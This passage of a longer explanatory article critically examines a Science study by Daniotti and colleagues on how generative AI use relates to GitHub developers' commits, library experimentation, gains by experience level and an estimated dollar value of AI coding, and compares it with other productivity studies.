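The fixed-effects model uses only how far each person moved from their own usual level. Comparing Ana with Ben directly might suggest that AI users produce less, since Ben uses more AI and makes far fewer commits. Ben's output rose by 10% while his AI share stayed the same, so 10% is the model's estimate of the growth everyone had that autumn. The same growth would have taken Ana from 100 commits to 110. She made 114, which is 3.6% more, and the model attributes the extra commits to the 29-point rise in her AI share.

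The developer constant controls for traits that stay the same throughout, such as talent, education or a habit of committing after every small change, but not for things that change along the way, such as a new job, a deadline or a new project.

The quarter constant removes whatever affects all developers equally, such as holidays or general growth in GitHub activity. It also removes any benefit of AI that reached everyone at once. If AI improved the documentation of popular libraries, for example, people who never used AI would gain too, and β would not include that gain. The quarter constant can't remove events that affect only some developers. Many people began building software around language models in 2023, and they may have made more commits that year and also used AI more than other programmers.

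The average developer in the preprint's regression appears in only about four quarters. Developers who appear in just one don't affect the estimate of β, because there is no other quarter to compare it with. Quarters with no commits must also be excluded, since a developer's AI share is an average over the quarter's commits. The model can therefore show whether developers do more in active quarters as their AI use rises, but not whether AI leads them to contribute in quarters when they otherwise wouldn't have.

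### How large is a 3.6% rise?

If an increase in AI use from 0 to 29% goes with 3.6% more commits, β is about 0.12. A developer who usually makes 50 commits a quarter would make about 52. Nobody would notice this difference in one person, whose commits may double or halve for unrelated reasons, but it can show up in an average over 100,000 people. The average also hides a sharp split by experience, with the gains going to senior-level developers.

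In this model, each increase of 10 percentage points in AI share is associated with about 1.2% more commits, whatever the developer's starting share. A rise from 0% to 100% would mean about 13% more commits, though that extrapolates well beyond the average level of use. Daniotti and colleagues tested whether the benefits appear only above some threshold or grow unevenly as use increases, and found little evidence of either.

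The 3.6% gain in commits is small compared with AI's 29% share of functions. If every AI-written function had been in addition to what people would have written anyway, developers would have produced 100 functions for every 71 they would have written without AI, an increase of 41%. AI probably wrote mostly code that people would otherwise have written themselves. They may have spent the time they saved on work that leaves no commit, or on something other than programming.

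Noise in the AI share also shrinks the estimate and makes the margins of error less reliable. Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024) show in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* that treating a model's output as ordinary data can bias estimates and invalidate statistical inference.

The estimate changed between the preprint and the published paper, which is another reason for caution. The preprint's regression table gives β as 0.073, with a standard error of 0.014. At an AI share of 30%, that means about 2.2% more commits (95% confidence interval roughly 1.4% to 3.0%), close to the preprint's headline figure of 2.4%. The published figure of 3.6% lies outside that interval, although both versions study US developers on GitHub over the same years. Choices about the sample and the calculation apparently shift the estimate by more than the preprint's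 margin of error.

Daniotti and colleagues also ran the regression on two narrower sets of commits, and both rose by about the same 3.6% as total commits. One set contains commits that change several files, which usually require the developer to understand how parts of a program depend on each other. The other contains commits that add libraries, which in the temperature project would include the chart commit but not the spelling correction. If AI had merely led people to make more trivial corrections, total commits should have risen faster than either set. But the number of files changed is only a rough measure of how substantial a commit is, since renaming one variable can change twenty files.

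### Could something else explain the link?

A developer who starts a new project may make more commits because there is a lot to write from scratch. Their AI share may rise too, because much of the new code is routine, such as reading files and handling settings, and ChatGPT writes that well. The regression would link the extra commits to AI even if the developer would have made just as many without it.

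Even a small rise in AI use during new projects could produce the published result. In a hypothetical case, AI has no effect on commits, and developers start a new project in one quarter out of four. In those quarters they make 50% more commits and their AI share is 6 points higher. If their AI share also varies for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the regression would show a gain of about 3.3% at an AI share of 29%. I made these numbers up, but a 6-point shift is modest for someone starting a project from scratch, so this explanation is hard to dismiss.

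Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, studied 5,346 GitHub developers who began using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between April 2025 and January 2026. They dated each developer's start by the first commit that named Claude as a co-author, and compared early adopters with developers who had not adopted it yet. Commits rose sharply in the month of adoption. The number of programming languages a developer used in a month rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9 before adoption.

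Quispe and Xu point out that someone may install Claude because they have just decided to write a program in an unfamiliar language. That decision would then explain both the adoption and the new language. When they excluded every commit that Claude had co-authored, about two-thirds of the rise in languages remained. Claude's own commits therefore don't account for the whole rise, but a new project could still explain the remainder, because the developer would write part of it without Claude. They therefore describe their results as associations rather than settled causal effects.

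The regression could also understate the benefit of AI. People often turn to AI when they are stuck, and a developer who spends three weeks on one difficult bug makes few commits.

Experiments avoid both problems, and they generally find larger gains. Daniotti and colleagues averaged the results of several earlier experiments and calculated that they imply a productivity gain of 6.0% to 15.7% at an AI share of 29%. Those experiments measured how quickly people finished tasks rather than how often they committed code, but they still make it more plausible that AI caused some of the increase in commits. Daniotti and colleagues think measurement error is a promising explanation for their own lower estimate, though they note that the experiments may also have studied different kinds of people.

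Other observational studies can give much larger estimates. Demirer and colleagues used a matched event study, which follows developers from the time they start using a tool and compares them with similar developers. They found a 40% cumulative rise in commits from autocomplete, the oldest kind of tool they studied. They had records of AI use, so they didn't have to infer it from code. But people may adopt a tool just as they start a big project, and adopting a tool is a different change from moving from 0 to 29% AI-written functions.

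### Could AI change how people divide their work?

More commits don't necessarily mean more finished software, or even more code. Before ChatGPT, a developer might have spent an afternoon on the charting function and made three commits, for the axes, the line and the labels. With ChatGPT, they get the whole function at once and may put it in a single commit. Another developer might become more cautious and commit after every suggestion they accept, so that they can easily undo it. Both end up with the same chart but a different number of commits.

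Smaller commits probably don't explain the whole 3.6% increase, because commits that import libraries and commits that change several files both rose about as much as commits overall. Splitting the same work into smaller commits would add few that import libraries, since a file needs to import a library such as matplotlib only once, however many commits the developer makes while working on it. Splitting would also tend to lower the fraction of commits that change several files.

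The released data would allow a stricter test of the new-project explanation. *Data from* includes each developer's commits and AI share by project as well as by quarter. Researchers could give each developer a separate constant for each project, which would compare their work on a project with their own earlier work on it. Switching to a busier project could then no longer create the link between AI use and commits, although the busy early months of a single project still could. The dataset also includes lagged measures of AI use, from earlier quarters, which researchers could use to test whether commits rise after AI use does or only at the same time.

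### The placebo test

As a placebo test, the preprint repeats the analysis on data from before 2022, when nearly all detections of AI use were errors and there should be no real effect. If detected AI use still went with more commits, something other than AI would have to explain the link.

The coefficient for commits was −0.108, with a standard error of 0.086. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.06, which includes zero and narrowly excludes the preprint's main estimate of 0.073. This is evidence that the classifier did not tend to mistake very productive people's code for AI code, because that error should have made the coefficient positive.

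However, the placebo regression doesn't appear to match the main one, because its table lists quarter constants but no developer constants. It also explains only 21% of the variation in commits, compared with 64% for the main regression, as we would expect if the developer constants were missing. Without them, the test would mainly compare different developers, while the main result compares each developer with themselves, so the test would be poor at detecting whether a developer's own code looks more machine-made in busy quarters.

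Even a perfectly matched placebo test couldn't rule out the new-project explanation. Starting a project in 2020 couldn't raise a developer's AI use, because ChatGPT wasn't available yet.

The preprint also reports the placebo test inconsistently. Its text gives p-values from 0.05 to 0.22 across the outcomes, but its table includes a coefficient of −0.002 with a standard error of 0.019 for libraries new to the dataset, which implies a p-value of about 0.9. The main text of the published article does not mention a placebo test.

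### How strongly do the authors claim that AI caused the rise?

Daniotti and colleagues acknowledged in the preprint that they had not optimized their design for estimating causal effects. In the article, they use causal language in the abstract, where they write that output "consequently increased by 3.6%", and in the discussion, where they write that AI adoption "substantially increases output". In the results section, however, they write that AI use "is associated with" the 3.6% increase.

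In the journal's longer summary, Daniotti and colleagues also write that generative AI "increases productivity" but is "associated with" more experimentation with libraries. Both findings come from the same kind of regression, so the evidence doesn't justify a stronger verb for the commit finding than for the library finding.

The study's main text covers several limitations, including the focus on open-source Python and the lack of data on code quality, but not the possibility that a heavier workload or a new project raises both AI use and commits. Given the experiments, AI probably did raise output somewhat, but the regression can't show that the increase was 3.6%, so "associated with" is the more accurate wording.

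### New libraries and new combinations

Daniotti and colleagues also studied whether AI changes the kinds of programs people write. They looked at which libraries developers import, especially which ones they use together.

According to the preprint, the researchers used 2019 as a baseline and, for each later quarter, counted the libraries and combinations of libraries that a developer had not used in the baseline or any earlier quarter. Suppose the person who wrote the temperature chart had already used numpy and matplotlib, but never together. The chart adds a new combination but no new library. If they had never used matplotlib, it adds a new library and a new combination. A second chart with the same two libraries adds nothing.

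The authors take new combinations of libraries as a sign that a developer is moving into a new kind of programming, because libraries tend to be specialized. Some draw charts, while others process human language, handle web pages or work with databases. Someone who has always combined numpy with matplotlib and now combines a web library with a database library is probably building a different sort of program. Fang, Herbsleb and Vasilescu, whom the article cites, also treated new combinations as signs of innovation in earlier research.

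In the article, developers with an AI share of 29% add an estimated 2.7% more new combinations than they would with no AI use. The preprint's tables cover more outcomes, and the percentages below are calculated from its coefficients at an AI share of 30%.

| Outcome per quarter (preprint) | β (standard error) | Increase at 30% AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 0.073 (0.014) | 2.2% |
| Different libraries used | 0.111 (0.019) | 3.4% |
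| Different combinations used | 0.063 (0.016) | 1.9% |
| Libraries new to the developer | 0.070 (0.027) | 2.1% |
| Combinations new to the developer | 0.108 (0.032) | 3.3% |
| Libraries new to the whole dataset | 0.018 (0.014) | 0.5%, not significant |
| Combinations new to the whole dataset | 0.098 (0.029) | 3.0% |

Most of these increases may simply reflect developers doing more work. Someone who makes more commits has more chances to try a new library, even if they are no more inclined to experiment than before, and the preprint's equation doesn't adjust for the number of commits. In the article, commits rose by 3.6% and new combinations by 2.7%, so there is no sign that developers added more new combinations per commit. In the preprint, new combinations rose faster than commits, but the estimates are too imprecise to support a firm conclusion about the difference.

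Quispe and Xu tried to separate these explanations for programming languages. They found that the lasting part of the increase came from people doing more work across more languages, rather than from each commit mixing more languages. AI could still be widening the range of what people produce, but mainly by helping them do more work.

The placebo test is also less reassuring for combinations than for commits. Before 2022, the coefficient for combinations new to the developer was 0.066, with a standard error of 0.045. It isn't statistically significant, but its confidence interval, about −0.02 to 0.15, includes the preprint's main estimate of 0.108. The test therefore can't rule out that classifier errors alone would produce a link of that size.

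### Are the new libraries just clutter?

An AI model may import an obscure library that the program hardly needs. If that happened often, new combinations of libraries would be weak evidence of what developers are trying to build. Daniotti and colleagues ran two checks, and the results changed little in either.

For one check, the study kept only common libraries, described in the text as the 5,000 most common libraries but in a figure caption as the 5,000 most common combinations. If obscure libraries had caused the increase, it should have mostly disappeared.

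For the other measure, they sorted libraries into 124 broad categories and looked for new combinations of categories. A developer who switches from one charting library to another no longer counts as trying something new, but one who adds a database to a charting program may. This measure is better evidence that developers were entering new areas, because it depends on what libraries do rather than how common they are.

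Neither check would remove any cases where AI adds popular libraries that the developer didn't ask for. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a chart may get code that also imports pandas, a widely used library for handling tables, even though their data is a short list of numbers. They would have a new combination of common libraries, possibly from different categories, without having tried a new kind of programming.

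Developers can also use a library through AI without knowing how to use it themselves. Quispe and Xu make the same distinction for languages, calling what they measure "a production frontier, not a skill frontier". A Python developer can direct an agent to write a program in Rust, for example, without being able to write Rust unaided. Daniotti and colleagues write that AI helps developers "expand their capabilities", which is true if capabilities include what people can do with AI. The import records don't show what they could do without it.

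### New to one developer, or new to everyone?

In the preprint, Daniotti and colleagues claimed that AI also helps advance the collective frontier, meaning that developers try combinations of libraries nobody has used before. They based this on the 3.0% increase in combinations new to the whole dataset. They found no significant increase in libraries new to the dataset, so the gain came from combining existing libraries in new ways. They called these combinations "new to the world", but they could check only the code they had collected, and a company might already have used the same combination privately.

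The authors conclude more narrowly that AI is "pushing individuals' capabilities", and the main text gives no separate result for combinations new to the whole dataset. They cite a study by Doshi and Hauser titled "Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content".

Many developers can try something new to them while adding little that is new to the whole dataset. If ChatGPT recommends the same two libraries to a thousand developers who have never combined them, each tries something new, but the dataset gains at most one new combination. The preprint's result suggests that AI did more than spread familiar combinations. *Data from* still includes counts of what was new to the whole dataset, so other researchers can check whether that result holds in the published sample.

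## Do only experienced developers gain?

The average rise was 3.6%, but senior-level developers gained 6.2%, while early-career developers, who use AI more, showed no statistically significant change. Daniotti and colleagues report in *Science* that the library gains also went almost entirely to senior-level developers.

The evidence that experienced developers gained is stronger than the evidence that less experienced ones did not. Some studies of other programmers, including randomized trials (which assign access to a tool by chance), find larger gains among the less experienced.

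### What the article reports for each group

In the Perspective, a short commentary that *Science* published with the article, Wu and Vasilescu describe the experienced group as people with six or more years of GitHub activity. The article's main text doesn't give a cutoff for senior-level developers. By Wu and Vasilescu's cutoff, someone who opened an account in 2020 counts as early-career for the whole study, even after four years as a professional programmer.

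The main text also gives no number for the early-career group, although a figure plots the estimates for both groups with 95% confidence intervals. A rough value follows from the two published numbers if the overall 3.6% is close to a weighted average of the two groups' gains:

| Weight of senior-level developers in the average | Implied early-career gain |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5% |
| 40% | 1.9% |
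| 50% | 1.0% |
| 60% | −0.3% |

In a fixed-effects model, a group's weight increases with the number of developers in it, the number of quarters they appear in, and how much their AI share changes. This calculation therefore can't distinguish a small gain from no gain.

Daniotti and colleagues write in the discussion that early-career developers "do not appear to benefit much from genAI", which leaves room for a small gain. But in the longer summary that accompanies the abstract, they write that the gains "accrue exclusively to senior-level developers". The wording in the discussion fits the evidence better.

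### Why "not significant" does not mean zero

A result is conventionally called statistically significant if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. A result can be non-significant either because there is no effect or because the data are too noisy to measure a real effect precisely.

A significant result for one group but not the other also doesn't show that the groups differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the estimated gain is 6.2% for veterans and 2.0% for newcomers, each with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. The veterans' gain is significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7% to 9.7%, but the newcomers' interval runs from −1.5% to 5.5% and includes zero. The interval for the 4.2-point difference runs from −0.8 to 9.2 points and also includes zero, so the two groups might have gained equally.

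A direct test would put both groups into one regression with an extra term:

log(commits + 1) = β × AI share + γ × AI share × senior + developer constant + quarter constant + error

Here "senior" is 1 for senior-level developers and 0 for everyone else. β is the effect for early-career developers, and γ is how much larger the effect is for senior-level ones. If the confidence interval for γ excludes zero, the groups differ significantly. The article's main text includes no such test.

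The preprint allows a rough estimate of what the test would show. Daniotti and colleagues reported a standard error that works out to about 0.4 percentage points at a 29% AI share for all US developers together. Splitting the sample into equal halves would raise it to roughly 0.6 points in each half. If early-career developers gained 1.0%, the gap of 5.2 points would be more than six times its standard error. The gap would lose significance only if the published margins of error were over three times as wide as these estimates imply. They may be somewhat wider, since the article uses fewer commits, but chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

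The choice of cut-off could matter more, given how much the overall estimate changed between the preprint and the article. *Data from* records experience as a continuous variable, so other researchers could run the direct test, try cut-offs of four or eight years, or estimate the gain at each level of experience.

### Could the data hide gains among newcomers?

Noise in the recorded AI share could shrink the estimate more for early-career developers than for senior ones, if early-career developers write fewer functions. But the difference in noise would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap. If both groups really gained 8%, noise would have to remove a bit more than a fifth of the effect to produce the senior-level estimate of 6.2%, and seven-eighths of it to produce the early-career estimate of 1%. The article's main text doesn't give estimates by experience that correct for this noise.

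Short histories are a more serious problem. The regression estimates the effect of AI from changes in a person's AI share, and someone who joined GitHub in 2023 has no quarters from before ChatGPT. If they used AI heavily from the first day, the data contain little about how much they would produce without it. A newcomer who wrote only eight functions in three quarters has a single window, so their recorded AI share is the same in all three quarters and they add nothing to the estimate of β, even if AI helped them a lot.

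People who leave GitHub could also distort the comparison. A beginner who would have given up on a project in the second month might keep going with ChatGPT and make five commits the next quarter instead of none. The regression excludes quarters without commits, so it can't compare those five commits with the zero that would have occurred without AI. It instead compares a busy first quarter with little AI use to a quiet second quarter with a lot, which counts as evidence that AI reduces output. The same can happen with veterans, but it is probably more common among beginners, who have more reason to give up.

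Some newcomers may also benefit in ways that commit counts don't measure. If ChatGPT halves the time a student needs for five assignments, the student has more free time but still hands in five, so the number of commits stays the same. A veteran who maintains a popular library usually has a long list of requested features, so they can use an hour saved on one to work on the next, which adds commits.

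The veterans' gain could also look too large if they return to public GitHub projects when they have something new to build, because new projects can raise both commits and AI use. The veterans are a selected group, so their gain may not apply to experienced programmers in general.

### Why might experience help?

Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior-level developers understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes more quickly. For example, ChatGPT might write a function that averages a year of temperature readings from a weather station that records missing readings as −999. An experienced developer may check for this out of habit and fix it in a minute. A beginner may see only that the program runs, and then spend the evening trying to work out why the average for January is −60 degrees.

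This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't measure how quickly developers found mistakes, how long they spent checking code or how good the code was. Poor checking could also raise the commit count instead of lowering it, because the beginner who misses the error will have to correct it later with another commit.

In the Perspective, Wu and Vasilescu propose that AI speeds up developers' work only once they have a minimum level of expertise. Below that level, generated code takes up working time because someone still has to read, edit and maintain it. They also distinguish between evaluating code and delegating work. Senior developers are practiced at deciding which tasks to hand over, how much freedom to allow and how closely to check the result, while juniors more often carry out tasks that others assign.

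The published split fits a threshold, but it fits a gradual increase equally well. If the gain grew a little with every year of experience, dividing developers at six years would still show a larger gain in the more experienced group. To show a threshold, researchers would need to estimate the gain for several narrower bands of experience and find a jump between two of them.

Delegation should matter more as developers move from chatbots to agents. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) covers Microsoft's rollout of two agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, in early 2026. The odds of trying Copilot CLI were 13% to 14% lower for engineers in the two most junior grades than for mid-level engineers, and about 22% higher for those one grade above mid-level. If half of the mid-level engineers tried it, 22% higher odds would mean that about 55% of engineers one grade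 up did. Senior engineers who tried the tool were close to mid-level engineers on measures of continued use. The differences in uptake don't show who became more productive. One developer in the study thought the tools suited senior people, who can break work into small pieces and review each one, and doubted that juniors could use them as effectively.

### Company trials find larger gains among juniors

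Early experiments suggested that AI would help beginners most. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked developers to write a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. Those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster. The effect varied between participants, in ways that suggested to the researchers that AI might help people move into software careers. But the task was small and well defined, and everyone started from scratch, so nobody had to fit AI code into a large existing program.

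In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues studied ordinary work in three randomized trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company. Each company gave a randomly chosen group of developers access to Copilot. Daniotti and colleagues cite increases from these trials of 26% in the rate of completing tasks and 13.6% in commits. Less experienced developers, meaning recent hires and those in junior positions, gained more.

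Many developers with access to Copilot didn't use it. At Microsoft, only 44% had adopted it after 29 weeks. Cui and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect of using it, by scaling up the effect of being offered it. For example, if an offer raises average output by 5% and half of the people accept, the gain among those who accept is about 10%, provided the offer has no effect on the rest. Scaling up also multiplies the margin of error. In the early months at Microsoft and Accenture, almost none of the effects of the offer alone were statistically significant.

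Random assignment rules out new projects as an explanation for the gains within each experience group. It doesn't show that experience causes the difference between groups, because recent hires may also be younger or do different work.

### Two open-source studies disagree about juniors

Hoffmann and colleagues used a natural experiment, with an eligibility cutoff in place of random assignment. GitHub gave Copilot free to leading developers of the most popular public projects, so the researchers could compare those who just qualified with those who just missed out. In the preprint, Daniotti and colleagues cite this study as finding a 5.5% increase in commits. Developers with access also shifted their time from managing projects to writing code.

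The shift in time that the *Science* article cites is weak support for its explanation of why senior developers gain more. *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI* (Ye, 2025) lists Hoffmann and colleagues among the studies that find larger gains for junior workers. It also reports that tenure in their sample averaged just under two years (706 days) and was at most just under four (1,420 days). If the *Science* article and the Hoffmann study count tenure the same way, everyone in the Hoffmann sample would fall on the early-career side of a six-year cut-off. These developers were leading figures in popular projects, so they may have been highly skilled, but their increase in commits suggests that people with short GitHub histories can gain from AI.

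Ye studied developers who contribute to the open-source projects of US public companies and found a result closer to the one in *Science*. AI models were trained on much more code in some programming languages than in others, so Copilot was more useful to some developers than to others. Ye scored each developer's exposure to AI by the languages they had used, then compared the most exposed quarter with everyone else, before and after Copilot's official launch in June 2022.

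Highly exposed developers became 1.16 percentage points more likely to contribute code to company projects in a given month. Ye also compares seniors, defined as people with above-median GitHub tenure, directly with juniors. Expected coding activity rose by about 9.2% more among exposed seniors than among exposed juniors. The main text of the *Science* article lacks this kind of test. Because Ye measures exposure rather than use, the study can't show whether juniors used Copilot less or got less out of it.

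Ye argues that juniors shifted their effort to creative work because they have more to prove to employers. Programmers write open-source code partly to show what they can do, and competent code is weaker proof of ability once an AI can write it. In Ye's data, all-junior teams highly exposed to AI produced projects worth 14% more, judged by how the company's share price reacted. Each senior added to a team of five reduced that gain by about 12 percentage points. Projects led by exposed juniors were also more novel than those led by exposed seniors.

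This explanation only partly fits the *Science* results. It could account for the missing increase in commits, but if newcomers had turned to more original work, one might expect them to try more new combinations of libraries. In the *Science* study, the senior-level developers did that. The two studies measure novelty differently, though. Ye compared descriptions of whole projects with earlier work, and a project can be original while using familiar libraries.

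### METR's trials with experienced developers

Experience alone does not seem to be enough to benefit from AI. Experienced developers did not gain from it in a trial that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran in early 2025. According to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects on which they had worked for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude models.

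In METR's trial, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). METR randomized tasks rather than people, so it could compare each developer with themselves and learn more from a small sample. But 16 people can't represent all experienced developers, and the trial included no beginners, so it couldn't show whether they would have done better or worse.

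METR began a second study in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The results moved in the other direction:

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, later study | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, later study | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later results is statistically significant, and METR considers them unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The study missed many of the developers and tasks that AI helps most, so the true time savings were probably larger. METR had also cut the pay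 from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off some developers.

METR believes that AI probably sped up experienced developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it offers no firm estimate. The 19% slowdown is still a reasonable result for the developers and tools studied, but it shouldn't be generalized to all experienced programmers, and it no longer describes how AI affects them.

### What could explain the disagreements?

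| Study | Work and tool | Meaning of experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniotti and colleagues | Public Python projects, any AI | Years on GitHub | 6.2% more commits for senior-level, no significant change for early-career |
| Cui and colleagues | Three companies, Copilot | Time at the company and job level | Larger gains for less experienced |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Popular public projects, Copilot | Under four years on GitHub for everyone | Larger gains for juniors, by Ye's account |
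| Ye | Public companies' open-source projects, Copilot | Above or below median years on GitHub | Coding rose 9.2% more for seniors |
| METR, early 2025 | Developers' own open-source projects, mainly Cursor | Years on the project | Tasks took 19% longer for experts |

The studies probably disagree in large part because they define "experienced" differently. An engineer with 15 years on GitHub who joined Microsoft last month is a veteran in the *Science* study and a recent hire in the company trials. Ye's sample had an average tenure of 2,690 days (more than seven years), so many of Ye's juniors may have been on GitHub longer than anyone in the Hoffmann sample. Both studies could be right about the people they cover.

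General programming skill and knowledge of a particular project may also have opposite effects on how much developers gain from AI. AI can help a recent hire find their way around thousands of unfamiliar files. The developers in METR's first trial already knew their projects, so they needed this help less and could often make a change themselves in the time it took to explain it. General skill, however, helps developers judge what AI gives them. If so, skilled programmers working on unfamiliar code would gain the most. None of these studies tested that combination directly. Researchers could start by using the project records in the *Science* dataset to check whether veterans' gains come mainly from projects that are new to them.

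Differences in setting could also produce gains for juniors at companies and no visible gain for newcomers on GitHub, even if AI saved both groups the same amount of time. A company usually has a queue of work waiting, so a junior employee can use the saved time to finish another task. On public GitHub, there may be nobody to assign the next task, and a hobbyist or student may stop earlier.

Differences in what the studies measured don't fully explain why their results disagree. METR timed individual tasks, while Daniotti and colleagues counted commits over a quarter, and a developer could take longer over each task yet make more commits by dividing the work into smaller steps. But the company trials also counted commits, and those rose by much more than in the *Science* study.

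The kind of AI help may matter as well. The company trials tested Copilot's autocomplete, while the AI share in the *Science* study misses many small completions. Junior developers may benefit from single-line suggestions, which are easy to check, but struggle with a 40-line function that arrives all at once. If so, the trials would capture gains among juniors that the GitHub measure mostly misses. Agents produce still larger pieces of work, but they can also run the program and correct their own errors, so it isn't clear that they favor experienced developers.

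### Skills and careers

The estimates in *Science* imply that AI modestly widens the output gap between experienced and new developers. For example, a hypothetical experienced developer who makes 50 commits a quarter would make about 53 with AI, while a newcomer who makes 20 would stay at 20, so the gap would grow from 30 commits to 33. This is a gap in output only, as the study did not measure skill or pay.

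Beginners who ask ChatGPT to explain each line of code may learn faster than they would from a textbook, but they may learn very little if they paste in whole functions. Scientific American reports that a January 2026 assessment by Anthropic suggested that relying too much on AI may affect how coding skills develop. Flat commit counts are not evidence that AI slows learning, because people can produce the same amount while learning more or less than before.

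Daniotti and colleagues warn that the gap in benefits makes the futures of early-career developers highly uncertain. Wu and Vasilescu connect the gap to the job market, where hiring for junior roles has slowed while demand for senior developers has grown. Ye also cites research showing a fall in entry-level hiring in work that AI tends to automate. But employers may hire fewer juniors because they expect AI to do the work, because they can no longer tell which applicants are good, or for reasons unrelated to AI. In any of these cases, the juniors who do get jobs could still gain from using AI.

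Ye provides more direct evidence on careers by matching GitHub accounts to LinkedIn employment records. Juniors with high AI exposure were 1.44 percentage points more likely to change employers in a given quarter. Among those who moved, the more innovative tended to move up and those who mainly wrote code tended to move down, while seniors showed no effect. This suggests that AI may widen gaps among junior developers, which comparing the average commits of juniors and seniors would miss.

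## How did the authors put a dollar value on AI coding?

Daniotti and colleagues estimate that by the end of 2024, AI was adding code worth $23 billion to $38 billion a year to the US economy. They multiplied two numbers:

annual value = labor cost of coding × increase in output

The authors estimate the labor cost of coding, which is what US employers pay each year for time spent programming, at $637 billion to $1,063 billion. For the increase in output, they use the 3.6% rise in commits at an AI share of 29%.

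"Value" here means what it would cost to pay people to write the extra code, not the profit companies make from it or the benefit to its users. A short payroll fix that saves a company millions would therefore count for less than a year of work on an app that nobody downloads, because the fix takes less of a programmer's time.

### How much do employers spend on programming?

No official statistic measures how much programming people do at work. Software developers spend part of their time in meetings, while statisticians and online merchants do some programming under other job titles. The authors therefore estimated how much programming each of about 900 occupations involves. The preprint describes the method in detail.

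They started with the *Task Ratings* file from O*NET, the main US database of what jobs involve. The database lists around 20 tasks for each occupation. For each task, the file gives the percentage of surveyed workers who do it at each of seven frequencies, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more".

People don't always spend the most time on the tasks they do most often. A developer may check messages every hour and write code twice a day, yet spend much longer on the code. To convert frequency into time, the authors gave each frequency a weight. In one version, a task done several times a day has a weight of 480, a daily task 240, and a task done more than weekly 48. They then calculated each task's share of working time by dividing its weight by the total for the occupation.

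The authors then used Llama 3.3, an openly available language model, to estimate how much of each task is programming. The example below simplifies the work of a group of statisticians to three tasks. The weights are real, but the other numbers are invented.

| Task | Frequency | Weight | Share of working time | Programming within the task | Programming as share of working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
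| Write code to analyze data | Several times a day | 480 | 62.5% | 90% | 56.3% |
| Write reports | Daily | 240 | 31.3% | 10% | 3.1% |
| Plan surveys | More than weekly | 48 | 6.3% | 0% | 0% |

Statisticians spend about 59% of their work time programming. If 30,000 of them earn $100,000 each, their total pay is $3 billion, and about $1.8 billion of that is for programming. Repeating this calculation for every occupation and adding the results gives a national total for programming pay.

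The preprint gives 12 versions of this total for 2023, using three prompts for the language model, two sources of wage data and two ways of turning frequency into time. The totals range from $440 billion to $746 billion.

| Prompt for the language model | Bureau of Labor Statistics wage data | Census survey data |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 5 | $641–647 billion | $734–746 billion |
| Score from 0 to 5, with a percentage range for each score | $440–443 billion | $528–533 billion |
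| Percentage from 0 to 100, with examples | $466–468 billion | $526–527 billion |

The method for estimating time changes the totals only slightly, which accounts for the small range within each cell. The census survey gives totals 12% to 20% higher than the Bureau's data does, partly because it includes self-employed people.

The choice of prompt affects the estimate most. The 1-to-5 scale produces totals 37% to 46% higher than the other two prompts because it has no score for a task with only a trace of programming. A score of 1 means 0%, and the authors convert a score of 2 to 12.5%. In one of the preprint's examples, the model gave a 2 to the task of locating buried pipes and wires before starting work, so one-eighth of the time spent on that task counts as programming. The 0-to-5 scale gave 5.5% for the same task, which still seems too high. Differences of a few percentage points have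 little effect for one occupation but add up to billions of dollars across the whole workforce.

To check their estimates of programming time, the authors compared them with the database's ratings of how important programming skill is in each occupation. The correlations were between 0.76 and 0.80, so the method ranks occupations sensibly. But this doesn't confirm the total, because the correlations would be the same if every estimate were double the true value.

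### Does the published range include more than wages?

The low end of the published labor cost range is 45% higher than the preprint's, and the high end is 42% higher. In the Complexity Science Hub press release, Feng says the US spends this amount "in wages", but the article uses the broader term "labor costs".

Employer costs beyond wages would explain the increase almost exactly. These costs are paid leave, supplemental pay, insurance, retirement plans and legally required benefits. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2023), a civilian worker cost employers an average of $43.07 an hour in March 2023, of which $29.70 was wages and salaries, so the total was 1.45 times wages. For private companies alone, the ratio was 1.42, based on the Bureau's *Private industry compensation costs averaged $43.11 per hour worked in December 2023*.

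The authors also updated their wage data. *Data from* contains national wage tables for 2024, while the preprint's totals are for 2023. One year of pay growth could explain an increase of a few percent, but not one of 42% to 45%. The article's reference list also includes a Bureau release on employer costs, so the published range very probably includes benefits as well as wages.

Including benefits makes sense, because an employer who hires someone to write more code has to pay benefits as well as wages, but it raises the estimate. With the preprint's wages alone, a 3.6% increase in output would be worth $16 billion to $27 billion.

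If the authors built the published range the same way as the preprint's, its upper end depends on the 1-to-5 prompt. Leaving out that prompt would lower the top from $1,063 billion to about $760 billion and put the value of AI coding at $23 billion to $27 billion. The lower end of the published range is therefore more credible than the upper end.

### From labor cost to dollar value

Daniotti and colleagues calculate the value under several assumptions about productivity. The table shows the result for each assumption at both ends of the labor cost range.

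| Assumed increase in output | Value if labor cost is $637 billion | Value if labor cost is $1,063 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6%, in Python only | $3.9 billion | $6.5 billion |
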